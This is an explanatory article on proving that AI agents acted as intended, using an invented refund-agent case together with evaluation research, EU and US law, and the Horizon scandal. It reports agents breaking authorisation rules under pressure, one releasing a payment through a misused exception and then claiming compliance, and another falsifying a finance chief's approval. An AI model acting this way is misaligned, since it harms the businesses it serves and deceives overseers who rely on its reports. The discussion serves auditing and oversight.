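# How to show that an autonomous software agent acted as intended: testing, proof, records and attribution

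## What has to be shown, and how certain it must be

An autonomous software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Most agents today run on a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and, given a description of a situation, writes what to do next. Businesses use agents to answer customers, move money, change files and operate other software. When somebody disputes what an agent did, or a buyer or regulator wants to know beforehand how it will behave, the people responsible for it have to produce evidence. They can draw on software testing, mathematical proof, record-keeping, auditing and the law of evidence, but people in these fields mean different things when they call a claim "shown".

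### A refund agent and its parts

In an invented example, a shop runs an agent that handles 10,000 refund cases a month. The agent may pay refunds of up to $200 on its own. A larger refund needs an employee's approval, and each approval is valid for one payment. One day the agent pays a customer $450 twice on a single approval.

The language model inside this agent can send $450 only by writing a tool call, which is a request to another program, in this case the payment system. The harness, the ordinary code around the model, runs the tool call, returns the result, assembles the text that the model reads next and manages its memory. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats the model and harness as one unit for testing. The double payment shows why, since the model may have asked for the money twice or the harness may have sent a single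 request twice after a connection timed out, and the customer's bank balance would be the same in both cases.

The trace is the ordered record of one run: its messages, tool calls, results and approvals. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of things when the run ends. An agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. In the shop's case, the agent's last message could mention "your refund of $450" while the payment ledger shows $900.

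The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, in this case the shop. An approval is a recorded permission from an authorised person for a particular action. A policy is a stated rule about what the agent may, must or must not do, such as the $200 limit or the rule of one payment per approval. The specification is the full statement of intended conduct, including every policy, against which people judge the agent.

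### Past conduct and future conduct

An auditor investigating the double payment wants to know whether the agent acted as intended that day. The shop's manager, deciding whether to switch the agent back on, wants to know whether it will act as intended next month. Evidence for one of these claims usually does not support the other, though it is easy to offer it as if it did.

The auditor is asking about a single event, so the useful evidence is what that event left behind: the trace, the ledger, the approval record and the memory of the employee who approved the refund. Good test results before release count for little, since an agent that passed 999 of 1,000 test cases may still have paid twice on the day in question. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that better training, adversarial testing and live defences make harmful actions less likely, but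 do not let anyone reconstruct an action already taken, check it against policy and attribute it to a responsible component.

The manager's question is about the violation rate, which is the probability that one run breaks a given policy under stated conditions of use. A single good run is weak evidence about this rate because a model's output varies from run to run, even on the same task. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts, which will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Good runs are even weaker evidence about rare failures. If the refund agent pays twice in 1 case out of 10,000, and cases are independent, the shop should expect one double payment a month on average, but about 37% of months will have none. A perfect record of a month without double payments would prove that the agent behaved well that month, but the agent could still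 have a fault that costs the shop money several times a year. Nor is one double payment enough to tell whether the next is due in a week or in ten years. A measured rate also applies only to the conditions of the test, so it may not hold after a change of model or a rewritten prompt.

Courts also sometimes have to predict the future from past events. Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008) reports a House of Lords judgment on when a court may take a child into care. The judges held that only a proven past event can establish a likelihood of future harm. A shop judging its own software is not bound by that rule, and it can gather evidence that a family court cannot, by running the agent thousands of times on trial cases.

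### Whose intention

"As intended" has at least four readings, and they can give different verdicts on the same payment.

One is the wish of the user, the customer who writes in. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, separates a person's immediate desires from their final goals and from standards they would never think to mention. The customer asks for $450, but their final goal may be compensation for a broken appliance, and they may assume without saying so that the money will go to the right card.

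On another reading, an agent acts as intended if it follows the rules of the operator, the business that puts it to work (in this case, the shop's limit and its approval rule). On a third, it acts as intended if it behaves as the developer that trained the model designed it to. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which the company's models follow its published specification together with applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Anthropic uses "principals" more widely than the definition above, to cover itself, operators and users, and trusts them in roughly that order, though users have some entitlements that an operator cannot override. An agent can therefore behave as its developer designed it to while disobeying its operator.

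Finally, there is the purpose that a supplier declares to a regulator. If the supplier declared that the agent was for handling refunds, and the shop began using it to rate customers' creditworthiness, the agent would be outside its declared purpose even if the shop, the developer and every customer were content.

In practice, these readings can lead to different verdicts. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Opus 4.5, handling a flight booking, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written but found a better solution for the user. An airline might well have preferred the solution that would have passed. So a claim that an agent "acted as intended" is incomplete unless it specifies whose intention is meant and which document records it. For the double payment, the shop's rules are the natural choice, and the agent clearly broke them by making two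 payments when one approval covers only one.

### The right result by forbidden means

In a variation of the example, the agent pays $450 once, to the right customer, who was owed exactly that amount, but without an employee's approval. The ledger shows no error, even though the agent has broken a rule.

Many rules can be broken without the final result showing it. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on training agents, gives the example of an agent that settles a billing dispute by phoning outside business hours. The settlement doesn't show when the call took place. In the paper's experiments, agents rewarded only for the final result learned to do the tasks but broke such rules on nearly every attempt. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a related pattern, in which an agent does what a request literally says but violates its intent or its unstated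 limits.

*HINTBench* (2026), a set of tests for risky agent conduct, usefully distinguishes unauthorised kinds of action from procedural faults. If a user asks for a comparison of three hotels and the agent books one, it has taken a kind of action that nobody authorised, even if the booking succeeds. If the user did ask for a booking but the agent skipped a required confirmation, the fault is procedural. The second $450 payment looks like a procedural fault, since making refunds is the agent's job but it did not get a fresh approval.

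An agent can complete its task and still break the rules. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models on simulated customer-service work for a retailer and an airline, including refund requests, then re-examined the runs that the benchmark had scored as successes. The share of these containing at least one violation ranged from 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral-Large-3 on airline tasks. The models are now old, and the definition of a violation is broad enough to include misstating a policy to the customer or leaving a question unanswered. About 35% of GPT-5's errors on the airline tasks were actions against the rules. A language model did the grading, but the researchers checked by hand all 131 airline successes in which it had found a violation and agreed with it in roughly 94% to 95% of them.

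More recently, *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 openly available models office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule. When the rule was in an internal document, the agents broke it in 32.2% of runs, and in 43.6% when the harness kept urging them to finish. When the user stated the same rule in the request, they broke it in 4.7% of runs, and in 8.5% with urging. Ignorance of the rule explains very little of this, because in 98.3% of the document-rule violations under urging, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool.

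One of their cases resembles that of the refund agent. A research grant payment needed two signatures and had one. The agent, running on the model Gemma 4 12B, tried to sign in the name of an authorised person, but the tool rejected the attempt. The agent then stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the harness prompted it twice to continue, it released the money through an exception meant only for payments that a bank had returned, and reported that it had followed the documentation. A check on whether the grant had reached its recipient would have passed this run. Lee and colleagues built every such task around a conflict between goal and rule, so their percentages do not predict rates for routine refunds, where most cases contain no conflict. Their results do show that evidence of a correct outcome cannot replace evidence about the steps.

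### How certain is certain enough

In law, the burden of proof determines which side loses if a fact is not established, and the standard of proof determines how certain the decision-maker must be before treating the fact as established. Which side carries the burden varies from law to law.

In most civil cases in England the standard is the balance of probabilities. The Law Gazette explains that a court is satisfied when it considers the event more likely than not. The court then treats the event as having happened, and its finding does not reflect any remaining doubt. In *In re B (Children) (Care Proceedings)*, the child-care case mentioned above, Lord Hoffmann described a system with only the values 0 and 1: "The fact either happened or it did not." Baroness Hale added that the standard should stay the same however serious the allegation or its consequences. A criminal conviction requires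 proof beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard that courts have generally declined to express as a percentage.

Auditors work with two levels of assurance. AUASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2017), an Australian edition of an international standard that the board has since replaced, defines both by the risk that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion about a materially wrong statement. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a greater risk and does less work, perhaps interviewing the refunds manager and comparing monthly totals but not testing the controls on payments, as a fuller engagement would. ICPAK's *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), from Kenya's institute of accountants, describes the same two levels in a newer standard for sustainability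 reports, where the conclusion is expressed in a negative form for limited assurance and a positive form for reasonable assurance. Even reasonable assurance is less than absolute, partly because auditors test selectively and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

Statistical confidence, by contrast, describes the reliability of a method. Lee and colleagues found that urging raised one model's violation rate by 24.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.5 to 32.0. The 95% means that if someone repeated the sampling and the calculation many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true value.

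| Measure | What it applies to | A conclusion of that kind about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | A disputed fact in a civil case | The agent made the second payment without a valid approval. |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | A criminal charge | The accused rigged the agent to overpay an accomplice. |
| Limited assurance | The shop's statement about its refunds, after limited checks | Nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. |
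| Reasonable assurance | The same statement, after fuller checks | In the auditor's opinion, the statement is correct in all material respects. |
| Statistical confidence | A rate, estimated from a sample | At 95% confidence, the agent breaks the approval rule in fewer than 1 in 1,000 large refunds. |

Putting all of these on one scale, with the civil standard at 51% and the test report above it at 95%, would be a mistake, as the last row of the table shows. Suppose the shop argues in court that, because of that test result, the disputed payment was 99.9% likely to be proper. The figure describes large refunds in general, but the court has to decide about one payment, and it has in front of it a ledger with two transfers and a file with one approval.

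The conversion also fails in the other direction. Suppose the shop has lost its records, and all anyone knows is that 60% of its large refunds that month lacked approval. Any particular refund is then more likely than not to have lacked approval, yet many lawyers would refuse to find so on that basis alone. The philosopher Gardiner, in *Legal Evidence and Knowledge*, traces this reluctance to a 1902 ruling in which a Maine judge required evidence "other than a majority of chances", and explains it by arguing that legal proof requires knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* presents the rival approach, which analyses evidence and standards of proof with the mathematics of probability. Even under that approach, the simple conversion fails, because the probability that a particular refund was improper must account for all the evidence about that refund and an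 estimate of how likely the breach was to begin with, and a confidence level includes neither.

Audit assurance provides no number to convert. According to AUASB, the level of assurance that an auditor plans to obtain in a limited engagement is "not ordinarily susceptible to quantification", and weighing the risks is a matter of professional judgement. AUASB also notes that the persuasiveness of evidence varies with its subject, including whether the subject is historical or prospective, so the same auditor may be able to conclude less about next year's refunds than about last year's. Whoever gathers evidence about an agent is therefore better off first finding out who will decide and by which measure.

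### What an investigator asks

An investigator looking into the double payment has to find out five things: what happened, whether it was allowed, who answers for it, why it happened, and whether the record can be trusted. Nian and colleagues give a similar list for auditors, but with context in place of cause. In their example, an agent sends an email, and the trace omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version and that a person approved the reworded one. Without those steps, an auditor cannot distinguish an ordinary email from an attempt to get around the check. For the refund agent, the context would include whether the first payment had appeared to fail. The cause is a further question, which the shop must answer before it can repair anything.

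It may be impossible to tell from the record whether the payment was allowed. Nian and colleagues allow for three verdicts on a rule: complied, violated, and undecidable from the record. If the shop's log does not include which approval each payment relied on, and approvals for other $450 refunds are on file, nobody can tell from the log whether the second payment reused the first approval or used a different one.

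The record may also be false, and the agent may have falsified it. Lee and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to file a regulatory return that still lacked the finance chief's signature. The agent added a false note that the finance chief had approved the return by email, submitted the return, and presented the approval as fact in its final report. An investigator who finds a second approval in the refund agent's file still has to establish who wrote it.

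## What laws and courts require as proof

A business that uses an agent, which EU law calls the deployer, needs to find out its legal duties before it starts using the agent, because nobody can later recover events the software didn't record. Those duties depend on what the agent does, which country it operates in, and who built it. A shop that bought its refund agent from a supplier has different duties from one that built its own, and both would have heavier duties if they used the agent for certain other work.

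### Logs and oversight under the EU AI Act

Most of the detailed duties in the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern systems it classes as high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes two groups: stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and systems embedded in products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts. An agent that only pays refunds belongs to neither group. If the shop used it to rate customers' creditworthiness, it would fall into the stand-alone group. Under Article 25, the shop would then take on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or markets it under their own name.

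The high-risk duties have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, these dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain all the articles discussed here. A system already on the market when its date arrives is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

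Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system", according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, the provider's monitoring after sale, and the deployer's monitoring in use. The Article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. There is no such list for other high-risk systems, such as a credit-rating agent. A log containing only "session opened" and "session closed" would hardly serve the three purposes, but Article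 12 does not specify how much more is enough.

Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. The limit to logs "under their control" matters a great deal for agents, because several companies usually hold an agent's records. The shop's harness may hold the tool calls, the model company the requests it answered, and the payment firm the ledger. Neither article obliges the shop to collect copies from the other two, so it has to secure access by contract.

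The shop also cannot keep everything forever, because a refund trace contains names, addresses and complaints. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves EU data-protection law in force for personal data handled under the Act.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, guard against trusting it too readily, override or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require a person to approve each action, except that two people must normally confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it.

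This works better for a system that advises than for one that acts. A bank employee can disregard a bad credit score, but once an agent has sent the refusal letter or the $450, it is too late to disregard its decision. Article 14 also requires that people be able to intervene, but it does not specify a record of interventions. A deployer that wants to prove its oversight was real would need to show who could stop the agent, what that person could see, and how long the agent took to stop.

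Two draft standards are meant to supply some of the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging for AI systems, sets out common capabilities and requirements for recording events, and a model of the information that a log should hold. In 2025 it reached the Draft International Standard stage, when national standards bodies vote and comment. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, so it corresponds to Articles 12 to 14. The European draft matters more in law because, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains, a standard for the Act creates a presumption of conformity once the EU publishes it in its Official Journal, and in July 2026 those standards were still to come. If a company followed such a standard, a regulator would have to show why that was not enough. An international standard has no such effect in the EU unless the EU adopts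 it and cites it in the same way. Until then, a provider that uses either draft can reasonably argue that its logging is adequate, but it does not benefit from the presumption.

### Product liability and the missing log

Regulators enforce the AI Act, while people harmed by defective products can bring claims under the EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which counts software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. It applies whether or not a system is high-risk.

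The Directive does not cover the double payment, because it compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and does not compensate a company for lost money. But if the shop also stores customers' photographs, and the agent deletes a family's pictures while closing an account after a refund, the family could claim against the agent's manufacturer. That would usually be the supplier, but it could be the shop, because the definition includes a business that develops a product for its own use.

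The family has to prove that the agent was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They cannot see the trace, so the Directive helps them get evidence. Once they have presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the material in an easily understandable form, and 40,000 lines of raw trace might not meet that requirement. Defendants can ask for disclosure from claimants on similar terms.

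The Directive also tells courts to presume some facts, all of which the defendant may rebut.

| What the family establishes | What the court then presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence that the court ordered it to produce. | The agent was defective. |
| The agent breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of damage. | The agent was defective. |
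| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage. | The agent was defective. |
| The agent was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect. | The defect caused the damage. |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and a defect, a causal link or both are likely. | The defect, the causal link or both, whichever the family could not prove. |

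If the defendant has the trace and withholds it despite the order, the court presumes a defect. The outcome is less clear if the trace never existed, or if the defendant deleted it under an ordinary schedule before anyone complained. The defendant can argue that it has disclosed everything at its disposal. The family would then rely on the last row of the table, arguing that nobody can reconstruct why a language model chose to delete a folder, and that a deletion nobody requested probably came from a defect. If the court agreed, the defendant would have to rebut the presumption without the record that might have shown that a customer's own click deleted the pictures.

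A missing log could also count as a breach of a safety requirement if the AI Act required that log. The family would still have to convince the court that the logging duty was meant to prevent this kind of damage, and the defendant could reply that the duty exists to help people monitor the system. Courts have not settled this question. A missing log therefore does not decide the case alone, but it deprives the defendant of the best means of rebutting a presumption.

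An injured person generally has three years to sue, counted from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for some injuries that are slow to appear. A company that deletes its logs after six months may therefore comply with the AI Act but have no logs to show a court two years later.

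### How a trace gets into an American court

In the United States, a judge must decide whether a record is what its owner claims before a jury can rely on it. Since December 2017, two provisions of the Federal Rules of Evidence have let parties do much of this with written certificates. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify that an electronic process produces an accurate result, so no live witness has to authenticate the record. Rule 902(14) does the same for data copied from a device or file, usually by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. If the hashes match, the copy and the original are the same for practical purposes. For the double payment, an engineer could certify how the harness writes its log, and whoever exported the log could certify the copy. The party offering the log must give the other side notice and a fair chance to contest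 both certificates.

These certificates establish only that the record is authentic. The opponent can still object that it is irrelevant or that it contains hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement by a person that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. The trace of a refund contains different kinds of material. The time at which the payment system accepted a transfer is a machine's output. An employee's message, "approved, one payment of $450", is a person's statement and may need the hearsay exception for business records. The trace also contains text that the agent wrote, such as the note in the previous section that falsely reported a finance chief's approval. A certificate for that log could truthfully confirm that the agent wrote the note at that time, even though the approval never happened.

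Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence. In the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), he writes that the hearsay rule probably does not cover AI output, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Rule 702, which requires expert testimony to be reliable, applies when an expert relies on AI. But it doesn't clearly apply if a party offers the output under Rule 902(13), or through a witness who merely "pressed the button".

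The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. The version it published for comment, which Law360 quotes, would have put "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert through the same reliability tests as an expert's opinion, with an exception for basic scientific instruments. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already handle sophisticated computer analysis. Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, among others, thought a problem already existed, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

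In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and redrafted it. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence and requires notice to the other side. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would let a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Some commenters had suggested unbiased validation tests as such proof. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it also declined to recommend action in June and sent the rule back for further study alongside the problem of deepfakes. LexVisio reported plans for a small conference on the draft in autumn 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

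Even if Rule 707 passed, it would probably not apply to most of an agent's trace. The redraft defines artificial intelligence broadly enough to include an agent, but the rule applies only where a human witness giving the same evidence would have to qualify as an expert. It would not cover a list of two transfers and one approval, but it would probably cover a model's written analysis of why the agent paid twice, or a test report in which one model graded another's conduct. Anyone preparing that kind of evidence would be wise to have an expert ready now. Under Rule 702, the party offering an expert must already show that the evidence is more likely than not to be reliable, and Furman's committee wants to write the same standard into Rule 104(a), which governs questions of admissibility generally.

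American civil courts treat a party that loses records more leniently than the EU Directive might. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court may presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it. If a careless loss harms the other side's case, the court can order lesser measures. The duty to preserve records begins when a party can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. For the shop, that may be the day a customer's lawyer writes about the refund, and the shop must then stop its routine deletion of records.

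### England's presumption and the Horizon convictions

English criminal courts assume that a computer was working until someone produces evidence that it was not "operating correctly", a common-law presumption described in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept computer records out of court unless the party offering them could show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed it in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, the official body for law reform. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that the Commission was wrong to base its advice on simple breath-alcohol testers. A technician can check a breath tester's single measurement against a known sample, but there is no such simple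 check for an accounting system used in thousands of branches.

The Horizon scandal involved that kind of system. The Post Office introduced Horizon, built by Fujitsu, in 1999. When the software showed a branch short of cash, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster who ran it for theft or false accounting. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* counts more than 700 wrongful convictions, and totals that include other prosecutors' cases exceed 900. In 2019, in a case led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, the High Court found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal began overturning convictions in 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024.

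People disagree about how far the presumption was to blame. The Solicitors Journal article calls the change in the law "fatal" for the subpostmasters, who had to rebut the presumption without the evidence they needed. The Ministry of Justice has attributed the injustices to deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence. These explanations are compatible, because the presumption left defendants to raise a doubt about Horizon while the Post Office held the data that would have helped them do it. Horizon's audit store recorded each branch's activity down to the keystrokes, but many defendants never saw those records.

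Section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters either. In *R v Shephard*, a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills had been working properly. If someone familiar with a machine's ordinary use could satisfy the section, a Post Office manager might have satisfied it for Horizon without knowing about any of its bugs.

In February 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed bringing section 69 back. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption can be "an enormous obstacle for defendants" (Parallel Parliament, *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*). But she objected that section 69 would now cover text messages, emails, medical records and printouts from the driver-licensing agency, and could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. She was more open to a rule for convictions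 that rest solely or mainly on computer evidence.

A narrower amendment followed in March. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), it would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, cited a letter in which the minister said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols before courts rely on their output. The amendment's supporters withdrew it because the government preferred to act through court rules.

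Work on those rules has been slow. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that it approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. Members also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the draft as encouraging compliance with existing statutory conditions. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which the committee made in June, contain nothing on the subject. Parliament has cleared most of the people convicted on Horizon's evidence but has left the presumption in place.

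Suppose the shop accuses the customer of tricking the agent into making the second payment, and prosecutors rely on the trace. The court would presume that the logging software had worked. The customer's best defence might be that the harness sent one request twice after a timeout, but the record of retries is on the shop's servers. In the March debate, as Parallel Parliament records, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone in that position could make their case without proper access to the system. The shop could best help the customer and protect its own credibility by keeping the error reports and retry records alongside the payments and handing them over willingly.

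"Operating correctly" is also hard to define for a language model. The servers can run perfectly while the model outputs a false statement that a manager approved a payment. Under section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, if the accuracy of a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, the party offering the statement as evidence must prove that the information was accurate. This rule fits a till into which a cashier types prices, but it fits less well when a model draws a false conclusion from true information that a person supplied. Courts could reasonably presume that the logging software worked and still refuse to presume that anything the agent wrote was true.

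### Trading records

Older EU rules for firms that trade on financial markets by algorithm, which have applied since January 2018, leave much less room for dispute about what evidence to keep. A firm using high-frequency methods must keep accurate, time-ordered records of all its orders, including cancelled ones, for five years. Reports of completed trades must identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and the one responsible for carrying it out. Each algorithm needs a code unique to its set of instructions or strategy, which the firm may not reuse for another algorithm. When a firm materially changes its trading software, it must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

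The rules also cover clocks. A 2017 regulation required firms using high-frequency methods to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) of the international time standard, while the limit for orders that people placed by voice was one second. Regulators need this precision because they reconstruct events from the records of many companies, and badly set clocks can make a cancellation appear to come before the order it cancelled. In 2025 the EU replaced the 2017 regulation with one that covers more kinds of firm.

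The refund agent has the same problem on a slower scale. Suppose the harness recorded a timeout at 10:00:01 and the payment system recorded the first transfer at 10:00:02. If the clocks agree, the harness timed out before the money moved. If they differ by two seconds, the money may have moved first, and the harness then ignored or missed the confirmation. An investigator who doesn't know how far apart the clocks were can't tell which happened, and the two faults need different fixes. No general law requires a shop to synchronise its clocks, but doing so is cheap.

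Trading rules can be this exact because orders on an exchange come in standard forms, with a price, a quantity and a named instrument. There is no standard form for the actions of an agent that answers customers in ordinary language and can use a dozen tools. Trading records can also show which algorithm placed an order, and when to the microsecond, but they need not include the reason for the price. Still, the rules on identifying each algorithm and recording who approved each change would apply to agents with little alteration.

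### What the rules leave undefined

For agents outside finance, the laws described here don't define the unit of evidence. An "event" under Article 12 could be a whole conversation, a tool call, or each time the harness resends a request. In the double payment example, a log of conversations would contain one event, while a log of requests might contain two. The Act doesn't specify which fields a log needs to answer a legal question, and its logging articles don't require logs to resist tampering.

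What counts as a change is almost as vague. Under the AI Act, a significant change in design can bring an older system under the high-risk duties, and a substantial modification can require a new assessment. Neither term was written with weekly prompt changes in mind. Replacing the model inside an agent probably alters its conduct more than most design changes do, but the deployer may regard it as routine maintenance, or may not learn that its supplier has done it.

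None of these laws sets an acceptable violation rate. Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court has to decide whether an agent that deletes the wrong folder once in 100,000 runs is defective by that standard. Article 14 also doesn't specify how many approvals one employee can check in an hour before the oversight becomes a formality.

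The rules described here also don't establish how much weight an agent's own explanation deserves, even if the shop asks why the agent paid twice and gets a clear, sensible answer. All of these regimes assume that a company or a person is behind the software, but they leave it largely to contract and agency law to decide who the agent's actions are attributed to.

A deployer can settle some of this before a dispute by writing down its rules. If the shop has written that one approval covers one payment, and that a resent request counts as a second payment if money moves twice, a court can at least compare the trace with a stated rule.

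## Writing intended conduct as rules that can be checked

Many instructions to agents are too vague to check against a trace. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 sets of security and safety tests for agents and found that 61% gave the agent no explicit requirements. Another 24% gave only goals such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without explaining "unsafe". By contrast, if an airline forbids the agent from helping once any part of a flight has been flown, an auditor can look up whether any part had been flown when the agent helped.

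### Gaps in the wording

Even rules that look precise leave cases open. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) examined the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated retailer and found 17 points at which a competent agent could justify more than one action. All 17 were visible in the text, before looking at any agent runs. Cao checks whether each clause covers the situation, settles the edge cases, combines clearly with other clauses, and relies on anything unstated.

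One of the retailer's clauses resembles the refund rule. Certain tools "can only be called once per order", but the policy doesn't specify whether a failed attempt counts. This ambiguity did no harm in the tests, because a successful change altered the order's status and the software then rejected any further change. The airline's software enforced less of its policy, so the agents had to interpret the rules themselves. They succeeded on 37% of attempts at tasks that involved a gap in the policy and on 51% of attempts at other tasks, partly because the scoring accepted only one of several defensible readings.

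The refund rule also has gaps. It doesn't specify whether store credit is a refund, or whether the agent may pay $150 twice on one order without approval. The shop should settle these points in the rule rather than case by case. Cao found that when the maintainers of the airline tests repaired individual tasks without changing the policy, they gave opposite answers to the same question in two tasks.

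### Four kinds of policy

The information a checker needs depends on the policy. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of policy.

Some policies, such as a ban on sending refunds to a cryptocurrency wallet, can be checked from the tool call alone. Others depend on earlier events. A $450 refund is proper only if an employee has approved it, but the tool call may look the same either way, so the checker needs the trace up to that point.

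Checking policies with time limits also requires reliable timestamps. If the shop decides that approvals lapse after 24 hours, whether a payment is proper depends on how long after the approval it was made. Finally, some policies concern the meaning of text, such as a rule against promising customers a refund that the agent has no authority to pay. A person or program has to interpret the messages to check these policies.

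Hong and colleagues estimated how many requirements ordinary code can enforce in policies for customer service, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant. They judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements within their scope, or 74%. All but five of the 93 needed only simple measures, such as checking the values in a tool call before running it. The requirements that code could not enforce concerned tone, invented information, following a set procedure, and common sense. These proportions are a rough guide because language models wrote the medical policy for the study.

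The refund rule depends on history, but the shop can reduce it to a simple check. If the payment system marks each approval as used when it pays, it can refuse a second payment that relies on the same approval. An auditor who wants to know whether that check worked still needs the rule written as a statement about the trace.

### The refund rule in temporal logic

In words, the rule is that every refund above $200 needs its own unused approval from the last 24 hours. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. The version that Kekatos and colleagues use can also refer to particular people, amounts and times. In that notation the rule could read:

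```
□ ∀c,a,m. ( refund(c,a,m) ∧ m > 200 )
          → ( ◆[0,24] approve(c,a,m) ∧ ¬ ●◆ ∃d,n. refund(d,a,n) )
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| refund(c,a,m) | The agent pays m dollars on case c, citing approval a. |
| approve(c,a,m) | An employee issues approval a for m dollars on case c. |
| □ | At every point in the trace |
| ∀c,a,m | For every case, approval and amount |
| ∧ | And |
| → | If the part before the arrow is true, the part after it must be true |
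| ◆[0,24] | At some point in the last 24 hours |
| ¬ | Not |
| ●◆ | At some point before the present one (● alone means "at the previous point") |
| ∃d,n | For some case d and some amount n |

The second line therefore allows a large refund only if an employee approved that amount on that case within the last 24 hours and no earlier refund, for any case or amount, cited the same approval.

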